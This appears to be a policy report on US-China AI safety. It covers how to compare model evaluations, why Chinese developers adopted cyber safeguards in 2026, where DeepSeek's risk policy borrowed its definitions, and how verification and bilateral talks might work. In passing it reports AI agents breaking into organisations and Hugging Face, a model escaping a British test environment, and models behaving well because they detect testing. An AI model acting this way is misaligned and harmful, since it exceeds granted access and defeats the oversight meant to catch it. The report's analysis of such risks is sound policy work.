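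| Same language | Whether both models got the requests in English, Chinese or both | DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading government narratives in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, as Ticong reports |
| Same filters | Whether the filters around each model were on or off | A US score with filters off gets read as the risk from the public version |
| An evaluator with no stake | Who paid, who chose the tests and who gains from the result | A commerce department that promotes US AI also grades its Chinese rivals |

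The right date depends on the question. Someone choosing a model to use should compare those on sale today, but someone asking whether DeepSeek is as careful as OpenAI should allow for the lag by comparing models of equal ability.

Whether to leave the filters on also depends on the question. To measure ability, the evaluator should turn them off for every model. To measure what customers get, the evaluator should test each company's own online service with its filters on, and run a separate test of open-weight models without filters.

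Every evaluator mentioned here has some stake in the results. CAISI answers to the US government, the Shanghai AI Laboratory has Chinese state backing, and DeepSeek paid Concordia AI. Readers can still check whether an evaluator chose its tests before seeing results, and whether another evaluator with the opposite interest reached the same conclusion. If CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory ran the same test on the same model and agreed, neither government could easily dismiss the result as propaganda.

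## Telling imitation from other causes

Tests can show that two models behave alike, but not why. In 2026 US companies began keeping their best hacking models from the general public, and within months four Chinese developers had taken steps against misuse of their own models. In December DeepSeek published the kind of risk rules that US companies had introduced three years earlier. The order of these events is not enough to show that China copied the United States.

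The cause matters because it helps predict how long a safeguard will last. A company that filters its training data because it fears what its model could do will probably keep doing so even if nobody checks. If it filters to please a ministry or a foreign customer, it may stop when the ministry or customer loses interest.

### How a practice spreads

Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" for the spread of a policy from one government to another. They usually distinguish between spread through learning, competition, coercion and copying for appearance, and companies can borrow from each other in the same ways.

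Suppose Maple, an invented Chinese developer, starts publishing system cards like Anthropic's. If the cause is learning, Maple has noticed that writing the cards helps Anthropic catch problems, so it will keep the useful parts and adapt the rest to its own models. If the cause is competition, perhaps a foreign bank won't buy from a developer without a card, and Maple will cover whatever the bank asks about. If the cause is coercion, a regulator requires the card, and Maple will publish what the regulation lists by the deadline. If the cause is imitation, Maple only wants to look like a serious developer, and it may copy Anthropic's headings and put very little under them.

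Learning from Anthropic and copying its appearance are both imitation, but the public gains much more from the learning.

Maple might also have borrowed nothing, since two companies with the same problem can reach the same answer separately. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* gives roughly this account of AI rules in Washington, Beijing, Brussels, Seoul and Abu Dhabi, describing the pieces as "emerging independently".

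That doesn't fit well with the history of the idea in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Senior Chinese figures later took part in the Bletchley summit and in a global statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In 2024, Concordia AI described a dialogue in Beijing at which Yoshua Bengio and other leading scientists agreed on five red lines, including deception and AI that copies itself. Chinese developers got these ideas partly through such forums, where Chinese scientists helped shape them, so "copied from the United States" isn't a good description either.

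### Six explanations and the evidence for them

| Explanation | How it spreads | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a US developer | Learning or appearance | Distinctive shared wording, a citation, staff who came from that company | The Chinese company uses a different method, or acted first |
| Responding to the same danger | It need not spread at all | The company acts when its own model becomes dangerous, and tests in private | The model is too weak to do the harm |
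| Obeying Chinese rules | Coercion | The safeguard matches the rule and starts with it | The safeguard came first, or goes well beyond the rule |
| Meeting EU law | Coercion | EU terms, a signature on the EU's code, action near EU deadlines | The company ignores other duties in the same law |
| Seeking foreign customers | Competition | Buyers ask for the safeguard, and the company advertises it to them | The safeguard drives those buyers away |
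| Protecting a reputation | Appearance | Action soon after bad publicity, with few details | The company acts in private, or publishes unflattering results |

Shared wording is evidence of imitation only if it is distinctive. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 company policies, nine from US-owned companies and the others from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Canada. The common elements it identifies include capability thresholds and security for model weights. A Chinese developer whose policy includes capability thresholds could therefore have taken the idea from many sources.

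A citation is better evidence of imitation because it names the source, although a company can also cite a respected document to justify rules it has already chosen. If staff have moved from one company to another, they could have brought an idea with them. Timing is most useful for ruling causes out, since a rule can't have caused something that happened before anyone knew of the rule. The strongest evidence is whether a company keeps a safeguard once it starts to cost money, but finding out can take years.

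Occasionally the cause is obvious. *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) reported that in September 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained DeepSeek's R1 to avoid toxic speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to illegal behaviour. That list closely follows Chinese content rules, and no US developer has a similar one. The retraining had little effect on performance, and the new model scored within 1% of the original on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The limits on hacking are much harder to explain.

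### The cyber limits of autumn 2026

Ding and Anderson wrote that Chinese developers were reducing their models' offensive abilities "following a government proposal" to ban the export of such technology. Infobae repeated the account in Spanish. "Following" can mean "after" or "because of", so the dates matter.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, and Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organisations |
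| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 |
| 17 July | President Xi Jinping praises open source and warns about the pace of AI |
| August | Z.AI warns organisations about flaws in their systems, then publishes GLM-5.3 |
| 13 September | An article by China's minister of state security warns about AI and hacking |
| September | TC260 publishes the third AI Safety Governance Framework |
| 16 October | The commerce and science ministries publish the draft export controls |
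| About 24 October | Moonshot launches Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| 4 November | Tencent launches Hy4 |
| 3 December | DeepSeek publishes its risk policy |

#### Why a week is too short

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro about a week after the draft appeared. By then Moonshot had filtered the data for two stages of training, produced an unfiltered version of the model and compared it with the filtered one. A company can't do this in a week with a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, so the published draft almost certainly didn't shape K3.1 Pro's training data. This is an inference from how training works, because press accounts don't say when Moonshot decided to filter.

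The draft could still have affected how Moonshot presented the model, because a week is long enough to rewrite an announcement and make the cyber limits more prominent.

Earlier signals from the government could have shaped the data too. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and launched it about 14 weeks after K3. During that time Chinese officials gave several public warnings and may have given private ones. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Xi urged his audience to "encourage open-source" in a speech on 17 July, but also that he worried about how fast AI was advancing.

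The September article was more specific. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six risks from AI, with political security first and cyberattacks second. According to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new phase in which AI attacks AI automatically. Moonshot's launch came about six weeks after Chen's article, which might have been enough time to change the last stage of training.

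Tencent launched Hy4 nineteen days after the draft. This case is easier to investigate because Tencent had published a preview of the same size on 28 August, and anyone with enough hardware could download both versions and compare them. If the preview is as poor at hacking as the final version, Tencent probably limited the training before the draft existed. If the preview is much better at hacking, Tencent changed its approach in September or October, and the draft could have been one reason.

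#### Which explanations fit

The danger posed by the models explains much of why Chinese developers are adopting safeguards. By July, K3 could complete a simulated attack on a company network, though only in one attempt out of ten, and a model trained further in the same way would probably have done better. Ding and Anderson report that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that the cyber ability of models, "and soon the bio ability", would become strong enough to do harm. Z.AI's warnings came in August, before the September article and the draft.

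Yao used to work for OpenAI, so he could have brought a safeguard from there to Tencent. But OpenAI's best-known method is to control who can use GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities, whereas Tencent left hacking material out of Hy4's training. The idea of filtering was also widely available. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model policy for developers to adapt, suggests both filtering training data and giving access in stages. Yao's career is therefore weak evidence about where Tencent got the idea.

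Chinese developers did learn from US companies in another sense. The summer's break-ins and the release of Mythos showed what such models could do, and Chen used US models as his examples. A Chinese developer could take the danger seriously because of American evidence and then choose its own response. Resembling Anthropic would have won it little favour at home. According to Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA*, Beijing was still accusing Anthropic in early autumn of raising alarms to push Chinese companies out of the AI race.

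Obedience to the government only partly explains what Moonshot did. The draft would ban exports of AI that is highly successful at writing and running malicious code. If Moonshot had mainly been worried about that ban, publishing an 81% success rate on a test of exploiting software flaws would have been reckless. Moonshot also described its aim in terms of the frontier of cyber capability, which isn't how the draft defines the banned tools.

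Charles Li of TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees cyber capabilities as strategic assets. If so, the government would want to keep those capabilities in China rather than remove them. What happened to Moonshot's unfiltered version would then matter, as would whether any Chinese agency can use it.

Protecting their reputations also gave companies a reason to adopt safeguards. In The Business Times' *Deepseek ‘AI of choice’ for hackers, who use it to boost attacks*, Li blamed DeepSeek's popularity with Chinese hackers on its "very low cyber guardrails". His firm had scripts and logs showing that groups affiliated with the Chinese government used the model. Báo Gia Lai's *AI trở thành vấn đề an ninh quốc tế* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot were due to brief the UN Security Council on AI risks on 23 September. They would therefore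 have wanted safeguards to report.

But if bad publicity were the main cause, DeepSeek should have acted first. Instead, Moonshot limited the successor to its K3 model six weeks before DeepSeek published a policy, even though TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving K3, which it thought too expensive for hackers to run. Reputation may still have played some part, because Moonshot had also been embarrassed when K3 escaped from a British test environment.

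Demand from foreign customers is the hardest cause to test. Companies outside China might prefer a model that is less useful to criminals, and Moonshot must comply with export rules to reach them. It would therefore behave much the same way whether it wanted to sell abroad or to obey Beijing. No published contract or customer request distinguishes these motives.

The dates rule out the published draft as the reason the developer filtered K3.1 Pro's data, and the difference in method makes direct copying of a US safeguard unlikely. The danger itself and earlier government pressure are both plausible reasons, and they probably acted together, though only the companies know how much each one mattered.

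### Where DeepSeek's four risk areas came from

DeepSeek's policy lists four risk areas, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lists four systemic risks. The table compares DeepSeek's list with the Code, the US frameworks and the framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

| Danger | DeepSeek | EU Code | Shanghai framework | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
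|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chemical or biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological or nuclear weapons | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, as sabotage |
| Automated AI research as a separate area | No | No, part of loss of control | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

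The topics on DeepSeek's list match the Shanghai framework best and the EU Code almost as well. Among the US companies, Google DeepMind comes closest to DeepSeek, but it added manipulation to its list two months after the EU published the Code, which Google has signed. The two lists may therefore be similar because both companies drew on the Code.

#### The wording

Shared topics are weak evidence of imitation because many lists overlap, but definitions are more distinctive. METR's model policy draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter and defines the same four risks. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the most detailed account of DeepSeek's definitions.

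| Risk | METR's text, based on the EU Code | DeepSeek's policy, from press accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Large-scale attacks |
| Weapons | Lower barriers to "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use" | Lower barriers to design, development, acquisition, release, spread and use |
| Manipulation | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Persuasion or deception, aimed at large populations or decision-makers with major influence |
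| Loss of control | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, perhaps because its values don't match theirs | An AI system departs from its goals and eventually escapes human control |

The entry on weapons is the most striking match because it lists the same six stages in the same order in both documents. Six items can be ordered in 720 ways, but the odds of a coincidence are better than 1 in 720 because anyone would put design before use. The choice of stages is stronger evidence against coincidence. Two people writing separately would be unlikely to both list release and distribution as separate steps and also both single out important decision-makers as targets of manipulation. The two definitions of loss of control share a general idea but not the wording.

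DeepSeek's policy also uses "systemic risk" as the EU does. Liu reports that the term appears in the policy's title and applies to everything the policy covers. In the Shanghai framework, systemic risks are one category alongside misuse and loss of control. The US companies organise their frameworks around capabilities and thresholds.

METR's text contains a version of DeepSeek's lowest tier. In METR's summary, the duty to protect unreleased weights doesn't apply to models inferior to an open-weight model already on the market. DeepSeek draws a similar line between L1 and L2, but uses it to decide how closely to examine a model before publishing its weights. The L3 tier and the separate decision on weights have no close match in METR's text. They suit a company that publishes its best models, which suggests that DeepSeek adapted what it borrowed.

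On weapons and manipulation, the EU text is therefore a closer source for DeepSeek's definitions than any US framework. But DeepSeek may not have worked from the Code directly. The wording could have come through METR's model policy, which is available in Chinese as well as English, or through Concordia AI, which called its November test of DeepSeek V4 Pro a "systemic risk assessment" a week before DeepSeek's policy came out. It could also have come through version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, whose definitions may have come from the Code.

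#### What DeepSeek says its red lines rest on

For the red lines, DeepSeek names a source. According to Guancha, its red-line analysis follows version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. It sets five kinds of red line across the four risk areas and defines them by that framework's three factors: the setting, the source of the threat and the model's capability. (The scientists in Beijing also agreed on five red lines, but a matching number proves nothing.)

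DeepSeek has also said that its red lines rely mainly on expert judgement and a developing international discussion. Delo.ua's *DeepSeek ограничит доступ к своим самым мощным моделям ИИ из-за риска кибератак*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the experts don't yet agree. DeepSeek calls the rules a precaution until global regulation is settled, and plans to revise them as expert opinion and international agreements develop. The two accounts are compatible, because the Shanghai framework is also based on expert judgement.

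If a Chinese developer cites a Chinese framework, that is poor evidence that it copied OpenAI or Anthropic. The US companies influenced the developer indirectly, by publishing the first documents of this kind.

#### Was DeepSeek trying to meet EU law?

Borrowing the EU's words doesn't mean that DeepSeek was trying to obey EU law. The timing would be consistent with that motive, because Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* says key provisions of the EU's AI Act take effect in August 2026, four months before the policy. DeepSeek's decision to pay for an outside assessment is also consistent with it, since METR's text also calls for independent assessors.

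However, DeepSeek had not signed the Code by December 2025, and a company trying to satisfy EU regulators would be unlikely to describe its rules as a stopgap until regulation arrives. METR's text also includes deadlines for reporting serious incidents and strong protection for unreleased weights, neither of which appears in press accounts of DeepSeek's policy.

DeepSeek had also known for almost two years that it might have trouble complying with European rules. In February 2025, Capacity's *DeepSeek* reported that the firm LatticeFlow had tested smaller models derived from R1 and concluded that they "definitely would not pass" tests under the AI Act. LatticeFlow sells help with compliance, so it had an interest in finding problems. The problems it reported included biased answers and leaked instructions, neither of which DeepSeek's policy addresses.

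#### Was it for show?

DeepSeek seems to have tested for these dangers long before it published any rules. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported that the company had run such evaluations internally. The report relied on one unnamed person, who may have wanted to make DeepSeek look good. If the report is right, DeepSeek was doing at least some of this work when it could expect no public credit.

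Guancha noticed on 4 December, the day after DeepSeek published the policy, that the company had taken the file off its website, and described the contents from copies that other people had saved. By then people were already asking whether DeepSeek was about to give up open weights. DeepSeek may have removed the file to correct a mistake, or because an official or a worried customer objected. Removing it so quickly would be odd whether the company had published the rules to win praise or felt bound by them.

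Someone with a saved copy of DeepSeek's policy could compare its definitions line by line with the Code, METR's Chinese text and version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, and probably find out which one DeepSeek used. DeepSeek's motive will be harder to establish until the policy hurts its business. Exame notes that companies choose Chinese models partly because they can run them on their own computers, so DeepSeek would risk losing some of those customers if it kept a model's weights private.

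## Whether shared standards could support coordination on frontier risk

DeepSeek's policy and the EU's Code of Practice describe some dangers in nearly the same words, so people working under very different governments can already share a vocabulary. A shared standard would go further by setting out, in an agreed text, what developers or regulators in China and the US should test or report, and how.

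Coordination depends partly on shared vocabulary. Suppose the US and China promise to warn each other about any "serious AI incident". A US official might think of an agent that breaks into a power company, while a Chinese official might also include a chatbot that spreads a banned political claim. An agreed definition would settle, before an emergency, which incidents require a warning.

A standard can also make test results comparable. The ExploitBench scores for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro can't show how much the model improved, because the testers may have used different settings. Having all testers follow the same written procedure would remove most of that doubt.

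Shared standards also give outsiders a baseline for spotting a breach. For example, if a company promises that its model will refuse 95 of 100 listed requests and the model refuses only 60, the company has broken its promise.

None of this gives a country a reason to comply. Whether it needs one depends largely on who suffers when it doesn't.

### When a country would adopt a safeguard anyway

Suppose a country that adopts a safeguard loses 2 points through staff time, delayed releases and lost sales. The numbers here are invented.

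In the shared-harm case, each country without the safeguard causes 1.5 units of harm to itself and 1.5 to the other. An open-weight model that helps someone grow a virus might be an example, because an outbreak won't stay in the country that trained the model. In the home-harm case, a country without the safeguard causes 2.5 units of harm to itself and only 0.5 to the other. A developer whose agents mostly damage its own customers' networks might be an example.

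| What the two countries do | One country's result under shared harm | One country's result under home harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | −2 | −2 |
| It adopts, the other skips | −3.5 | −2.5 |
| It skips, the other adopts | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Both skip | −3 | −3 |

Under shared harm, skipping the safeguard is always half a point better. It gives −1.5 instead of −2 if the other country adopts the safeguard, and −3 instead of −3.5 if the other country skips it. Both countries therefore skip and end at −3, although both would prefer −2. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A shared standard can describe the better outcome, but neither country will adopt the safeguard without some way to verify that the other has done the same.

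When the harm falls at home, adopting the safeguard is always half a point better for a country, even if it expects the other to do nothing. Neither country therefore needs a treaty or an inspector to make adoption worthwhile. A shared standard still helps because it saves each country from working out the safeguard alone.

A country that skips the safeguard causes 3 points of total damage in either case, so the need for verification depends on where the harm occurs as well as how large it is.

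Verification also has to be quick. Suppose each country drops its safeguard as soon as it catches the other cheating, and the points in the table are monthly. A country that cheats secretly gains 0.5 points a month until it is caught, then loses 1 point a month because both countries are now skipping the safeguard. One month of retaliation cancels the gain if discovery takes two months, but it takes a year of retaliation if discovery takes two years. False alarms are also harmful, because two countries that were both keeping their word would each lose 1 point a month.

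Real safeguards fall between the two cases. Filtering hacking material out of an open-weight model looks closer to the case of shared harm, because hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Supervising agents inside a company is closer to the case of home harm, at least for the United States, where OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face. Of these safeguards, a country is least likely to adopt a pause in training on its own, because it would bear the whole burden while both countries shared the benefit.

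A government can also skip a safeguard that is in its own interest because it misjudges the numbers, for example by putting the damage to itself at 1.5 when it is really 2.5. Evidence from abroad could change that decision without any agreement.

The model's main weakness is that it treats each country as a single decision-maker. A developer that skips a test saves the whole cost of the test but bears only part of the resulting harm to its country. So a government may still need a law to make its companies do what is good for the country.

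### What each side could check

| Safeguard | What an outsider can check | What needs the developer's help |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and abilities of an open-weight model | Nearly everything about the released version, with or without added filters | Nothing, apart from versions the developer keeps private |
| Refusals and abilities of a closed model | How the public version answers, through an ordinary account | The model without its filters, and any restricted version |
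| Data filtering | Whether the finished model is poor at the filtered subject | The training data, and an unfiltered version for comparison |
| Testing before release | Whether results came out by launch day | Dated test records |
| Vetting of users | Very little | Customer records |
| Security of weights | Very little, unless someone steals them and the theft becomes public | An inspection of the company's systems |
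| A limit or pause on training | Rough clues, such as a data centre's power use | Records of computing work |
| Controls on internal use | Almost nothing | Activity logs and access to staff |

At present, testing of the other country's models is mostly one-way. British and American institutes can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it as they like. A Chinese institute can't do that with the leading US models. Chinese officials asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos without success, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a set of short essays from June 2026. A Chinese negotiator could fairly ask what access the United States would give in return.

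Even the easy checks may get harder. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities were discussing restricting foreign access to the country's most capable models, while the United States was considering limiting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. If more Chinese developers keep their best models private, as Alibaba has, outsiders will also need permission to test them.

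#### Proposals for checking the rest

The fullest recent proposal is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind the report. Its contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, MiniMax, SaferAI and the British Standards Institution, among others, but the list includes none of the main US developers.

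The report proposes verification at three levels. Reviewers would first examine a company's commitments and compliance records, then test how its models and systems behave. At the technical level, it suggests exploring hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record of what it is running, and privacy-preserving audits, in which an inspector confirms a fact about a model without seeing the company's secrets.

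A company might promise to test every model before release to see whether it helps with biological weapons. The company's records could show when it ran the test and what it found. An outside test could show whether the released model still gives such help. Hardware attestation might then confirm that the model on the company's servers is the version the company tested.

Each level can fail. A company can keep incomplete records, and a model can behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Attestation requires trust in whoever designed the chip. Most of China's AI computing relies on American chips, so a Chinese developer has reason to worry about what they might report. A US inspector might be just as wary of a Chinese chip. The technical methods are the least developed, which is presumably why the report mentions only exploring them.

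Many countries lack more basic arrangements. The report assessed 24 countries on public information up to 31 August 2026 and found that fewer than 40% had relatively stable arrangements for red-teaming and safety audits. Only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses. The report warns against ranking countries by these figures, but they suggest that an international inspection system would have few national arrangements to build on.

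### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment argues for "AI safety in parallel", an approach that could start without inspectors. Each country would reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other did, and talks would help both do it better.

Officials and experts would share limited information about new threats and how to test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. US researchers have more experience with these tests, while Chinese regulators have more with mandatory registration, testing and technical standards. Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from China's regulatory methods without copying its political controls.

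The talks would also give each side some idea of what the other is doing. Without that, leaders will tend to assume that their rival is racing ahead with no safeguards. Although Sheehan doesn't expect the two governments to trust each other, he expects experienced officials to notice whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, which is useful evidence but not a guarantee.

Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly argues for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. The Center for American Progress, a liberal US think tank, also wrote before the September talks that they required mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust.

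Self-interest may not be enough to make a country act if most of the damage from its developers' models would fall on people elsewhere. The country may understand the risk perfectly and still do nothing. Competitive pressure can also keep developers from acting on risks they understand. Anthropic has studied these risks as closely as anyone, and it still dropped its promise to pause.

Sheehan can reply that his plan doesn't rule out binding agreements. He treats them as a bonus, admits that his approach may prove insufficient, and doubts that an enforceable agreement is possible now. Under his plan, a government might also learn from better tests that what looked like a shared harm is a harm at home, because its own hospitals or power companies are at risk. Safety in parallel is therefore a good way to begin, but it can't by itself produce safeguards that neither country wants to pay for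 alone.

#### Looking for subjects in the documents

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents to find topics the two sides might discuss. They collected the documents in April 2024, read them line by line in the original languages, and marked each passage about a type of risk or a way of governing AI. They then rated the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak.

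The researchers found at least moderate overlap on every major risk except privacy. Areas of strong or moderate overlap included telling users how a system works, making systems reliable, and involving many kinds of organisation in governance. The researchers sensibly left out international declarations, which can reflect diplomatic politeness, to focus on what each country told its own people.

But two governments can agree that AI should be reliable without agreeing on any test of reliability. Agreement may also have the least effect on the subjects that are easiest to discuss. The sample was unbalanced, with about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and one of its main US sources, President Biden's executive order on AI, is no longer in force. The researchers settled disagreements over the ratings by discussion and did not calculate how often independent readers would have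 agreed.

The researchers' best defence is that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on preventing accidental nuclear explosions while competing in almost everything else. They argue that such cooperation usually begins with sustained talks about shared interests. On this view, discussing reliability is worthwhile if it leads to discussing how to test for it.

### Fears about leaked secrets and a slower United States

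Some American critics think the talks would be a mistake. One ChinaFile contributor summarises their case as being that Beijing has a long record of dissembling, on matters from military communication to arms control, and would use safety talks to complain about export controls. Neither side could easily verify that the other was keeping its promises.

Sharing tests has a more specific danger, because a good automatic test for hacking ability can also be used to train a model to hack. Sheehan accepts that there can be little difference between testing for an ability and building it. He would share techniques that improve safety much more than capability, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Those numbers are hard to estimate before anyone has tried the technique. If direct exchanges looked too risky, he would limit the conversation to general approaches.

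A safer option is to share the format of a test and keep the tasks private. Two institutes can agree on how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and what counts as success, without exchanging any exploits.

The other fear is that safeguards would make the United States lose its lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in the AI talks, said in November that American laboratories had to keep that lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

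Some safeguards would slow the United States more than others. Warning China about an accident would take almost no research time. Testing before release takes longer. Under an executive order from June 2026, US developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. If only US developers waited, their average lead of about seven months would shrink by up to a month for each release. If Chinese developers waited as long, the lead would stay the same.

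An American lead also has limits as a defence, because a better model may help defenders find flaws sooner but can't stop someone from using a Chinese model they have already downloaded. The critics are right that talks could turn into bargaining over chips. Sheehan agrees, and says the United States should walk away if that is all China wants.

### The charge that a slowdown protects US dominance

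In mid-September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for more moderate frontier AI development. CNA reported that the state newspaper China Daily called this a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance and complained that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". The Global Times, also a state newspaper, compared Anthropic's proposal to a Cold War playbook, and a foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering".

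The charge is partly right. If everyone stopped training tomorrow, the United States would keep the strongest models and most of the computing power. The US government also still restricts China's access to chips, and it tightened the rules again on 16 November.

A rule against publishing dangerous weights would also be lopsided, because it would fall mainly on Chinese developers. It would hurt defenders too. Hugging Face used Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents, because more tightly restricted US models had proved less useful for the work.

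The best reply is that not every safety standard would lock in the current leaders' advantage. A standard with a fixed threshold applies first to whoever reaches it first. If a standard required extra protection for any model able to take over a defended company network, US developers would have to comply months before most Chinese developers. Anthropic has also delayed its own training, which would be a strange choice if its aim were to protect a lead. China's own Governance Framework warns about models that escape from tests, so Beijing can't easily dismiss the danger as an American invention.

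China Daily's complaint about exclusion is an argument for including China in writing the standard. It would not be a reason for Beijing to refuse a standard that China helped write and that applied equally to closed and open models.

### Official contact from Geneva to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not last. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 analysis, blames this mainly on the people who ran them, diplomats and security officials who had neither authority over frontier models nor the expertise to test them. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

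Contact resumed at Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted a foreign ministry spokesman confirming on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to government talks. Bessent said at the time that the countries would work out a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, though the Asia Society noted that Washington had issued no parallel statement.

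Officials then met briefly at G20 events. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios spoke with China's science minister on the sidelines of one event, where both countries signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies.

The first formal exchange took place during trade negotiations in New York and Washington on 20–23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ slightly. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said the next exchange would happen "by" November, while China's State Council used "AI"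 and said "in" November. More importantly, neither side had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

#### What November produced

Before the next leaders' meeting, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state report that quotes his speech. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that the two countries would continue the dialogue in Shenzhen.

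The preparations looked limited from outside. A new US-China trade council met by video on 13 November, but China's commerce ministry did not name AI among the subjects, Global Times reported. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

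Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests a sharper difference between the two leaders.

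The next day Bessent said both leaders had agreed that AI should never take major military action without a human involved. That goes beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it concerns militaries rather than companies, and the press reports rely on Bessent's description rather than a joint text.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) didn't report what the guardrails would contain, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply. The announcement doesn't necessarily contradict the Euronews headline, because a president can reject global regulation and still want a deal with one country. But it was a notable change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win.

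The November contacts therefore produced a principle about military AI and a promise of something further. As reported, neither Trump's remarks nor Bessent's included an agreed test or a definition of an incident.

Placing the talks within trade policy could help or hurt them. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes the dialogue as the work of Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who have far more political weight than the officials at Geneva. But they also negotiate over tariffs, and chips are a constant source of friction, so the talks could easily turn into the bargaining that Sheehan warned against. The Straits Times reports that the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 and that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

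### Who would write and apply a standard

The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" on both sides, meaning that the people who know how to test frontier models are not the people who can decide what happens to them.

In the United States, CAISI is the main centre of testing expertise. It has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but the agreements are voluntary and CAISI can't block a release. Its position is also insecure. In April 2026, the White House removed its new director after four days. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations, although its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared in July.

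The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's nearest counterpart to foreign institutes for international work. It is a network of research institutions that can talk with those institutes, bring Chinese specialists together and circulate voluntary commitments, as it did with CAICT in 2025. It can't order Moonshot to hand over a model or stop DeepSeek from publishing one. The Cyberspace Administration of China has power over public AI services, but the Asia Society finds that China still lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

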